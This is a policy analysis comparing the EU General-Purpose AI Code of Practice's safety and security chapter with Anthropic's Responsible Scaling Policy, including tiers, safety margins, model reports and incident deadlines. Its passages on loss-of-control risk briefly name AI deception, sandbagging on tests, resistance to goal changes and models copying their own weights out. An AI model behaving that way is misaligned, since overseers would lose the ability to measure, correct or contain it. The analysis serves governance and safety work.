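The European Commission published the finished Code on 10 July 2025. Its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers the text in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the AI Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the strict rules to the most capable ones.

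The chapter has ten commitments. The first six cover the steps from writing a Safety and Security Framework to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and then protecting the model. The table matches each measure to the nearest clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which had been in force for two months when the Code came out. The RSP covers only catastrophic risks, so the lack of a matching clause does not mean that the company ignored the subject.

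| Code | RSP 2.2 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Contents of the Framework | Sections 2 to 4 | Code adds a forecast of when the next tier will arrive |
| 1.3 Yearly assessment | Section 7.2 | Code covers more; RSP requires an outside reviewer |
| 1.4 Copy to the regulator | Section 7.2 | Code requires the full text; RSP promises notice to the US government in some cases |
| 2.1 Identifying risks | Section 2 | Code requires four risks and a search for others; RSP has thresholds for two |
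| 3.2 and 3.3 Tests and risk modelling | Section 3.2 | Largely the same |
| 3.4 Probability and severity | None | New |
| 4.1 Tiers | Section 2, Appendix C | Same form, but Code tiers must be measurable |
| 4.1 Safety margin | Section 3.2 | Code requires one; RSP had dropped its fixed margin |
| 4.2 Going ahead or not | Section 6.2 | Code covers more risks; RSP is more exact about pausing training |
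| 5.1 Safety mitigations | Section 4.1 | RSP is more detailed |
| 6.1 and 6.2 Security | Section 4.2 | Code covers more insiders |

### Writing the Framework

Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tells a signatory to describe its process for assessing and limiting systemic risk, and in particular:

- the points at which it will run lighter tests during a model's life, and why it chose them;
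- its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers, with reasons;
- in outline, the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier;
- when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to go ahead, and how;
- who is responsible for what, and how it will update the document.

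The tiers and their safeguards have the same form as the core of the RSP, which pairs each capability threshold with "Required Safeguards". The Code requires less detail about the safeguards than the RSP gives for ASL-3, which has seven criteria for deployment and four for security. But signatories must outline safeguards for every tier, whereas Anthropic had left its upper levels open. Anthropic expected that a model able to help a state's weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards, and planned to define them later.

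The Code lets developers decide when to run the lighter tests, based on time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. The final text drops the fourfold increase in effective compute that the chairs had used as an example in the first draft. That threshold matched the RSP and was the detail that pointed most directly to Anthropic, which kept it in its own policy as one of two triggers for a full assessment.

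The Code newly requires developers to forecast when they will build a model in a higher risk tier. Anthropic already made forecasts, but they were informal and covered only how far further training and better prompting might raise a model's test results before the next round of testing. Under the Code, the forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers may pool their forecasts, but each developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Forecasts are useful because some safeguards, especially security against skilled thieves, take a long time to build. A developer that expects to reach the next tier in a year has to start now, and the AI Office can check whether it has. But nobody yet forecasts AI capabilities reliably, and the Code sets no penalty or correction for a forecast that turns out badly wrong.

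### Deadlines and the yearly assessment

The developer must approve its first Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If the developer uses all the time allowed, the AI Office will have the Framework for about a week before the release. The Framework does not need the AI Office's approval, so the short window matters less than it would in a licensing system, but it leaves the office little time to object.

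The RSP included no comparable duty to a regulator. Anthropic published the policy and promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Under the Code, the regulator sees the whole Framework, while the public may get only a summary.

Signatories must assess their Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. A serious incident or a change in how they train their models could be such a reason. They must check whether the Framework is adequate for their models, including those they expect to have over the next 12 months. They must also check whether they have followed the Framework, list any failures and the reasons for them, and plan how to fix anything that could cause more failures.

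Anthropic had promised an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. That review covered whether the company had followed its main procedures, and expressly excluded whether the results were good. The Code's assessment is broader because it also covers whether the procedures were the right ones. Anthropic's RSP is stricter on independence, since the Code allows a developer's own staff to do the whole assessment. Signatories must send the AI Office every updated Framework, with a changelog explaining what they changed and why, but Measure 1.4 does not mention the assessment.

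### Identifying the risks

A developer identifies risks in two ways under Commitment 2. It searches for risks of its own, and it adds four that the Code specifies for everyone:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)*: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
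- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model distorts the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Of the risks the Code specifies, only CBRN has a close match in the RSP. Anthropic had two thresholds for CBRN and two for automated AI research. The Code treats automated research as one of several possible causes of loss of control, alongside deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Anthropic addressed some of the other causes, but only in the written case it required once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

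Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them for "ongoing assessment", with tests before or after release, and argued that the abilities that help attackers might also help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. The argument is reasonable, because finding a flaw in software is also the first step in repairing it. Under the Code, a signatory could still set a cyber tier with fairly light safeguards, but it would have to define the tier first and justify the safeguards, and could not put off the question until a later version of its policy.

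Harmful manipulation was the risk furthest from Anthropic's practice. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. The Code nevertheless requires measurable tiers for it. A developer could, for example, compare how far a model shifts people's opinions with how far a skilled human writer does. It is much harder to say what size of shift would endanger an election, so a developer may end up with a precise number that means little. But a risk may also grow while a company waits to understand it fully. In a recital (an introductory clause that guides interpretation), the chairs favored acting early and invoked the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is incomplete.

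The developer's own search for risks starts from the types of harm in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Examples include major accidents, concentration of power, discrimination, and harm to privacy, the environment and animal welfare. The developer then checks which of these meet the rest of the definition, including the condition that a risk be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

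That condition probably excludes many risks. Weaker models can also discriminate or leak personal data, so a developer could conclude that these risks are real but not systemic. Rights groups, who had argued during the drafting for a longer compulsory list, would then be left with a search that often finds nothing. Still, the developer must describe the search in its report to the AI Office, whereas the RSP required no such search. Anthropic chose its priorities from commissioned research, expert advice and talks with other companies.

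For each risk it identifies, the developer also writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. The RSP's "threat models" are similar, combining an attacker, a method, the abilities the attacker lacks and the resulting harm. Anthropic went a little further, promising to make a convincing case that it had missed no scenario with substantial risk.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The rules on tests and risk modelling add little to what Anthropic was already doing. Both the RSP and the Code require tests that bring out a model's full abilities, on the assumption that attackers will try hard. The RSP requires researchers to give the model enough resources to show what a realistic attacker could get from it, while the Code requires them to match the skill of the attackers in their scenarios. The RSP also has Anthropic test a version without safety training, and under the Code, test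 teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate.

The Code requires developers to limit the chance that a model deliberately does worse when it detects a test, a behaviour called sandbagging. Anthropic's clauses on testing do not mention this. Anthropic set a month as its target for finishing tests, while the Code gives 20 business days, a figure kept from the March draft, as a guide to how much time testers need.

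After the tests, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of the harm for each risk (Measure 3.4). The RSP never required such estimates. Anthropic went directly from a capability to a set of safeguards, and said these would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" without stating how likely or severe the remaining harm was.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, found the same gap in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Marta Ziosi had been a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment. She and her colleagues wrote that the companies connected their thresholds to risk only implicitly and seldom explained how a test result translated into likelihood or severity. They compared this with aviation, where the industry accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The *International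 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that company frameworks typically have no numerical limits on risk, unlike aviation and nuclear power.

The Code requires much less than aviation does. A signatory can express its estimate as a percentage chance of a given amount of damage in euros, but it can also write "moderate" or "unlikely, high impact". That is understandable, since aircraft engineers have decades of accident data and nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted bioterrorism. A number without such data behind it might mislead people more than a verbal estimate. But a company could easily write a one-word estimate after deciding to release the model, so much will depend on whether the AI Office asks for the reasoning behind it.

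### Tiers and the safety margin

The signatory must next determine whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to set tiers for each of the four specified risks. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, though the signatory may add other factors, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.

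This is a capability threshold under another name, but several of the conditions are stricter than Anthropic's practice. Some RSP thresholds would be measurable enough to qualify. The company estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, and a model would cross the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds on automated AI research if it caused two years of such growth in one, roughly a thousandfold increase. The lower CBRN threshold is vaguer. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how to define it specifically, kept a private list of worrying capabilities instead, and said the comparison with 2023 resources was hard to make in practice.

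Under the Code, a developer must always have at least one defined risk tier that its models have not yet reached. This is closer to Anthropic's first RSP than to version 2.2. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped this approach in 2025, saying that thresholds do not come neatly grouped in levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

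The final text is looser than the drafts in another respect. The chairs had wanted each developer to name a tier at which a risk became unacceptable, and in March they offered two partial examples. In July they required only a tier that the model had not reached, and gave no examples. A developer can therefore define tiers that all have matching safeguards, with none that requires it to stop, which is also how the RSP works. The final text also drops the March rule that criteria had to align with recognised best practices or AI Office guidance. The criteria must now be "appropriate", and the developer must justify them.

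This leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers had a poor record of setting their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve company frameworks against principles from high-risk industries, including whether the company stated the most risk it would accept, and found low scores. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the main protection comes from fixing the tiers in advance, so that developers cannot loosen them to suit a release. This is only partly right, since Measure 1.3 lets a signatory revise its Framework, including the tiers, although the AI Office receives the new version and an explanation of the change.

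The developer must also add a safety margin, which has to allow for:

- growth in the model's abilities after the assessment;
- errors in the assessment, such as tests that did not bring out everything the model can do;
- safeguards that attackers get around or switch off.

Anthropic's first policy had such a margin, the sixfold gap in effective compute. Version 2.2 kept only a general allowance for improvements over the following months, because the company thought the science of testing was too immature to support an exact figure. The Code requires a margin again but doesn't set its size. That seems a fair answer to Anthropic's objection, because a developer needs a margin more when it doesn't know how wrong its tests are.

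Finally, the developer must decide whether the "overall" systemic risk is acceptable, not only each risk separately. The RSP treated its thresholds one at a time, and by that logic a model just short of the tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation would need no extra protection.

### A biological-weapons threshold rewritten as a tier

The following example is invented, including all the numbers. A developer's company framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. To turn this into a tier under Measure 4.1, the developer needs something to measure. It chooses a test of 200 laboratory problems on which specialists with doctorates score 60 per cent on average, and sets its tiers by the score:

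| Tier | Score | What the developer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 60% | Ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | 60% to 84% | Filters on dangerous answers and stronger security; with the filters on, outsiders must not be able to get a score of 40% or more, margin included |
| 3 | 85% or more | Safeguards that the Framework describes in outline |

The developer then takes a new model through the process:

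1. *Test score.* A version without safety training, with good tools and prompts, scores 49 per cent.
2. *Margin.* Outside testers have raised the scores of earlier models by up to 8 points, so the developer adds 8 for under-measured ability. It adds 5 more for better tools and prompts over the next six months. The total is 49 + 8 + 5 = 62 per cent.
3. *Tier.* Since 62 is above 60, the developer treats the model as tier 2, although the measured score was 11 points short. It estimates the risk without further safeguards as "unlikely, catastrophic" and judges it unacceptable.
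4. *Safeguards and a second round.* The developer adds the filters and the security. Testers who try hard to get past the filters now reach only 22 per cent. It adds 15 points for tricks that nobody has found yet, which makes 37 per cent, below the limit of 40. It changes the estimate to "very unlikely, catastrophic" and accepts the risk.
5. *Forecast.* The highest tier that any of its models has reached is now tier 2, so the Framework must say when tier 3 will come. From the scores of its last three models, the developer forecasts 10 to 24 months, with even odds by month 15.

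The developer may release the model if the other risks, and the overall risk, are also acceptable.

Anthropic would probably have reached the same decision under the RSP, because it treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. The Code adds a way for the AI Office to check the arithmetic, by asking for the test results behind the 8-point margin or comparing the forecast with what happened.

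The example also shows a weakness in letting developers choose the boundary. If the developer had set it at 65 per cent, the same model would have stayed in tier 1 and needed no new safeguards. The average score of specialists is a sensible place for a boundary, but a score on written problems is an uncertain guide to what a malicious person could do in a laboratory. The Code requires a justification but does not say what makes one adequate. In August, METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the safety chapter, with sections for the acceptance decision and for estimated timelines to higher tiers. It shows developers how to structure their own frameworks, but they still have to choose the numbers.

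### Going ahead or stopping

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, signatories must act before going ahead. They may have to withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. They then add safeguards and repeat the process from risk identification onwards.

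The RSP has the same basic rule but is more exact about training. Anthropic would monitor a new model during training and pause the run if the model became as capable as an existing one that still lacked its required ASL-3 security. The Code mentions development but does not say how a developer should tell when to stop a training run. It also does not list deleting the weights, which is Anthropic's last resort. The Code is stricter in that it covers more risks and requires action as soon as a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will become unacceptable.

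The Code has no counterpart to Anthropic's clause on competitors, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had already crossed a threshold without them. A signatory that used such a clause would still have to show that its model's risks were acceptable.

The Code concerns risks "stemming from the model", and a developer may consider what other models on the market can do when it analyses those risks. It could therefore still make a similar argument, that its model adds little risk because people can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI already explicitly assesses the risk that a model adds to a baseline, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and Microsoft seems to do the same. The Code does not settle whether this argument is valid. If the AI Office accepts it, each developer could point to the others, and the Code would lose much of its advantage over separate company promises.

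### Safeguards and the Security Goal

Safety mitigations are the safeguards that limit what a model does for its users. Measure 5.1 requires them to be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attempts to get around them, such as prompts that trick a model into answering or extra training that removes its refusals. Developers must take into account how they release the model. The Code lists possible methods, such as filtering training data or giving vetted users access first, but doesn't require any particular one.

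Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard was more demanding on paper. Besides adversarial testing and quick repair of breaches, it required several layers of defence and continued monitoring against evidence specified in advance. Anthropic also noted that a model with freely downloadable weights might never meet the standard, because users can easily remove its safeguards. The Code may be worded generally partly because it has to cover developers that publish their weights. It does require developers to test their safeguards more thoroughly the more their decision relies on them.

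Security is the area in which the Code asks most clearly for more than Anthropic had promised. Each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers it means to keep out. The goal must include:

- *outside attackers short of a state*, roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with strong hacking infrastructure but no access to the company at the start;
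- *insiders*, including senior managers, researchers, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out.

The first group resembles the attackers in the drafts' SL3 level, although the chairs no longer name that level as the requirement. It also overlaps with the criminals, terrorists and corporate spies that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered. Unlike that standard, the Code also includes insiders who have standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic had removed these "sophisticated" insiders from ASL-3 two months earlier, in May 2025, arguing that the dangers of a model at that level did not warrant defending against them.

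The Code also applies its requirements to more models. Anthropic kept models below its thresholds under ASL-2, which it expected to stop most opportunistic attackers. Under the Code, developers must set a Security Goal that covers both groups for every model with systemic risk. They may introduce the required measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, which could narrow the difference.

An appendix lists the measures, such as encryption of stored weights, a register of every device that holds a copy, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and isolated environments that stop a model from escaping. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The RSP named a similar range of controls but, unlike the Code, also gave an expected share of staff for security work.

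The Code exempts a model from its security requirement if a more capable model's weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. But this makes a developer's duty depend on what others release. If one company published the weights of a dangerous model, the requirement would no longer apply to any weaker model, including those of its rivals.

### Risk-management standards as a second source

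The cycle of identifying, analysing, accepting and mitigating risks is older than AI company frameworks. ISO 31000, a standard for organisations of any kind, recommends much the same steps (ISO, 2018). An organisation sets criteria for how much risk it will take, identifies and analyses its risks, and compares the results with the criteria. It then "treats" the risks, and treats them again if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The Code's Commitments 2 to 6 follow this order, and Measure 4.2 has the same loop. In the RSP, Anthropic instead starts with a short list of dangers and tests for those.

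Some of the Code's wording is also close to that of ISO's *Risk management* (2018), which defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". The Code's glossary has "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". Both documents define a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". The resemblance fits an aim the chairs stated in December 2024, which was to match existing risk-management standards.

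Several of the Code's additions to the RSP also match what the standards recommend. ISO 31000 recommends searching widely for risks, considering their likelihood and consequences, accounting for how they combine, and reviewing whether the whole system still works. These correspond to the Code's open search, estimates, judgement of overall risk and yearly assessment of adequacy. The estimates may also come from the AI Act, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad.

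The standards do not account for the tiers. ISO 31000 has no capability thresholds or fixed list of dangers, and Ziosi and colleagues found that general standards rarely use early-warning signs to trigger deeper testing, as companies do. ISO 31000 also has no firm rule against going ahead with a risky activity. Giving up the activity is one option among several, including insuring against the risk, keeping it by informed decision, or increasing it to pursue an opportunity. If no treatment works well enough, the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review. The Code's rule that a developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable is much closer to the company frameworks and the Seoul commitments.

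Ziosi and colleagues list the Code among proposals that "indirectly build both on risk management standards and frontier safety frameworks", and say these proposals often leave the relationship between the two implicit. Ziosi helped write the Code, so this carries more weight than an outsider's guess, although the memo does not trace the origins of particular clauses. Drafters could also have arrived at the risk management cycle without any company's help. Researchers did so in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which uses the structure of ISO 31000 to organise the unsolved problems of managing frontier AI risk.

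The freedom to set one's own limits could have come from either Anthropic or ISO. Anthropic decided for itself what counted as an acceptable risk, and ISO recommends that risk criteria reflect an organisation's own "values, objectives and resources". That advice suits a firm risking its own money better than one whose risks fall mostly on people outside it.

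## The final text: model reports, outside evaluators and public disclosure (July 2025)

The Framework covers all of a signatory's models. Under Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the signatory must also write a Model Report on each model it places on the EU market, telling the AI Office how it assessed that model and why it considers the risks acceptable. Developers already published system cards when they released models, so they knew how to write something similar. The duties on outside evaluation, internal responsibilities and incident reporting have much less precedent in company frameworks.

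### What a Model Report contains

The report centers on the developer's reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2). The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that relies on filters might say, for example, that its reasoning fails if outsiders find a reliable way to bypass them. If that happens, it must update the report. Naming these conditions in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain the evidence away later. The report must also describe how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

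The other measures require:

- *a description of the model* (7.1), covering its architecture, training and abilities, how people use it, and how the developer wants it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message);
- *the risk assessment* (7.3), with all test results that help to explain the risks, how the developer ran and scored each test, and how the scores compare with human ones;
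- *at least five random samples* of inputs and outputs from each relevant test (7.3);
- *safeguards* (7.3), including their limitations and how the security measures meet the Security Goal;
- *plans for the next six months* (7.3), in outline, including any use of other AI models to develop this one;
- *reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers* (7.4), where available, and a justification if no outsider tested the model;
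- *wider changes in risk* (7.5), such as a new way to improve models or a loss of legibility in their written reasoning.

The AI Office can use the five samples to check whether a developer's account of a test matches what the model did. The samples have to be random so that the developer can't choose flattering ones. But if a model does something dangerous in one test run out of 20, there is about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) that all five samples miss it. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent would take about 60 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, so the first five are mostly useful for showing it which tests need a closer look.

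### Claude Opus 4's system card, item by item

Anthropic published its 124-page *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May, two months before the Code came out. Anthropic wrote it for the public, whereas a Model Report goes to a regulator in confidence.

| Model Report item | Claude Opus 4 system card | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training | Sources of training data, training methods | Architecture |
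| Intended behaviour | Broad aims and a link to the list of prohibited uses | System prompt, ranking of instructions |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the model needed ASL-3 safeguards | Why the remaining risk was acceptable |
| Conditions that would undo those reasons | None listed | The whole item |
| How the company decided | Teams and officers involved | What outside testers' findings changed |
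| Test results | Scores and pass marks for many tests | Some weapons results |
| Random samples | Transcripts chosen to illustrate a behaviour | Random selection |
| Safeguards and security | Short account, with a link to a separate report | Security Goal |
| Next six months | General pledge to keep testing | The whole item |
| Outside reports | Names the US and UK government institutes that tested the model | Their findings |
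| Wider changes in risk | Tests of whether the model's written reasoning is faithful | New methods or architectures |

The match is closest on test results. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the first threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to it to rule out danger and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. This is roughly what the Code means by a safety margin, and the caution was justified because the groups were so small.

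Other results pointed the other way. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score above 80 per cent as evidence that a model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The release did not depend on this, since the stronger safeguards were already in place. In a Model Report, however, Anthropic would have to explain how it weighed the conflicting evidence.

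Anthropic withheld some weapons results from the public as too sensitive. The AI Office would receive them unless national security law prevented it. Anthropic could not hand over everything, because the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance.

Anthropic also assessed the model's possible welfare, which no measure in the later Code requires. The card's long section on alignment covers deception and attempts by the model to copy itself out of the company's systems, and fits the Code's loss-of-control risk well. The card covers manipulation only thinly by comparison. Anthropic tested whether the models refused requests for help with influence operations, but the card has no section on how persuasive they are.

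### A calendar for an invented release

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The developer plans the main training run and estimates that it will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| 15 September | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 23 November to 18 December | Public call for outside evaluators, open for 20 business days |
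| 25 January to 19 February 2027 | Outside evaluators test the model for 20 business days |
| 1 March | Release; Model Report due, or an interim report |
| 22 March | Last day for the full report if the developer has used the 15-day extension |
| 7 May | The developer finishes a new assessment and approves an updated report, because it is about to give the model powerful new tools |
| 10 May | Release of the new tools |
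| 14 May | Last day to send the AI Office the updated report |
| Mid-November | Next six-monthly update due |

The first deadline comes early because the European Commission expects developers to estimate their computation before the main training run starts. Developers who expect to pass the threshold then have two weeks to notify the Commission.

The Code lets a developer delay the full report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and describe any wider changes in risk. The AI Office therefore sees the developer's conclusion at release but may wait three weeks for the test results behind it.

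The developer never has to wait for permission. In the May example, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the tools, but it can send the AI Office the updated report up to five business days after approving it. The AI Office may first read about the change when people are already using the tools.

The six-monthly update applies to a developer's most capable models on the market and requires a full new risk assessment. It partly restores the fixed six-month testing cycle that the chairs had removed in March as unnecessary work. A developer can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

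### Outside evaluators before release

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outsiders to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with respect to that risk.
2. The developer looked early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still could not appoint a qualified one.

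A developer that uses the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This gives it a reason to search properly for evaluators, since missing evidence should make a release harder to justify. But the Code sets no minimum fee for evaluators and does not specify how much weight the uncertainty should carry, so a developer could offer poor terms, find nobody and slightly increase its safety margin.

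Evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, protect information securely and agree to keep commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate time, access and information, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. Evaluators also must not depend financially on the developer. A large consultancy such as Deloitte, which tested Opus 4 for biological risks, would probably meet that condition. A small testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI company might not, and such firms do much of the specialist work.

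The system card shows that Anthropic had already worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio as well as Deloitte, and that the US and UK government institutes had tested Opus 4 before release. Anthropic arranged all of this itself and decided how much to disclose. The Code makes outside testing the default and requires the developer to include available reports, subject to confidentiality agreements. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

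### Outside evaluators after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models once they are on the market, and gives examples such as user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. The more unusual duty is to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question;
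- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- the written reasoning of both, where it exists.

Access to the version with few safeguards matters most, for the same reason that Anthropic tests such versions itself.

Developers also promise not to punish these evaluators through legal action or technical measures such as blocking their accounts. The promise covers evaluators who follow the developer's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. The developer can normally delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days. The main weakness is that the developer writes and publishes the selection criteria, so it might exclude its sharpest critics by setting criteria they cannot meet, although the AI Office could object that the number of evaluators was not adequate.

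### Responsibilities inside the company

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation. They can choose their own arrangement, but the Code presumes that a developer complies if it follows this one:

- a committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk management;
- the executives who run research and products manage the risks that their own work creates;
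- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and does not run research or products;
- a head of internal audit, or someone similar, checks the whole system and reports to the board.

The Code's separation of roles follows the Three Lines model, which the chairs had cited in the drafts. Anthropic's process for Opus 4 had some of the same separation. One team tested the model and wrote the report, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the findings. The Code adds an internal audit function and keeps the executive who monitors risk out of the business that creates it. That separation is sensible, because someone whose main job is to ship a product has an interest in finding it safe.

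The Code also requires a "healthy risk culture". The examples it gives include telling staff every year about whistleblower protection and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 puts numbers on this, counted in days from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

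| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The model's role in the harm can be direct or indirect, and a reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm is enough. The shortest deadlines apply to events that may still be spreading, where a quick warning could help the authorities most.

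If a developer learns on 5 April that someone has stolen its weights, it must report by 10 April what happened, what harm resulted and what it is doing about it, but it can send the analysis of the cause later. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. If it does so on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. The chairs added in a recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, because a developer that fears liability would otherwise have a reason to stay silent.

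These deadlines come more from EU law than from company practice. The 2-, 10- and 15-day limits match those in Article 73 of the AI Act for high-risk AI systems, such as AI used in medical devices.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer that releases a smaller or slightly changed version of an existing model may learn little from repeating the full risk process. Appendix 2 lets it compare the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full process, with its Model Report already sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that developers know their own models well enough.

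The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. On relevant benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

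If the reference model scores 40, 55 and 62 on three biology benchmarks, a new model that scores 38, 55 and 60 meets the second condition. One that scores 38, 55 and 70 does not, even if its other results are lower, because the condition applies to every score.

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to do its own assessment of the model and send the AI Office a Model Report.

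Anthropic's rule was looser than the Code's. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 4 1 System Card* that the model, an update to Opus 4, was not "notably more capable" under the RSP and so needed no further testing, though the company ran some automated tests anyway. Under the RSP's fourfold trigger, a model with three times the effective compute of its predecessor could have skipped testing, but it would probably score too high for the Code's exemption.

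The Code's exemption has two weaknesses. First, models already on the market in July 2025 can serve as references without going through the Code's assessment, so Anthropic can use Claude Opus 4 as a reference based on its own tests. Second, small gains might add up. If each new model qualifies by comparison with the one before, the last in the series could be clearly more capable than the first. The ban on "material" increases in risk limits this, but only if developers also compare each new model with those before its immediate predecessor.

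### What the public sees

The AI Office gets the full Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. On request, it can also get detailed documents on the model's architecture, tests and safeguards, as well as the company's records of its key risk decisions. EU rules require the Office to protect confidential information.

The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Framework and each Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The summary of a Model Report need only give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, and a model that is similarly safe or safer needs no summary. CSET criticised these conditions for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of developers'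 safety practices.

The criticism is fair, since the developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. Outside researchers have often found faults in company tests by reading system cards, and they can't do that with a summary. There is a good case for keeping some results secret, such as exactly which steps of making a weapon a model can help with, but that would justify removing passages rather than requiring publication only when necessary.

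Developers may continue to publish more than the Code requires. Anthropic's system card is far more detailed than a high-level summary, and the company later began publishing separate Risk Reports. Its shorter web page on Claude 4, which gives the release decision and summarizes selected tests, is probably closer to the Code's minimum. A company under commercial pressure could replace its system card with a page like this and still comply. Outside evaluators with access after release partly remedy this, because they can publish findings that the developer would have left out.

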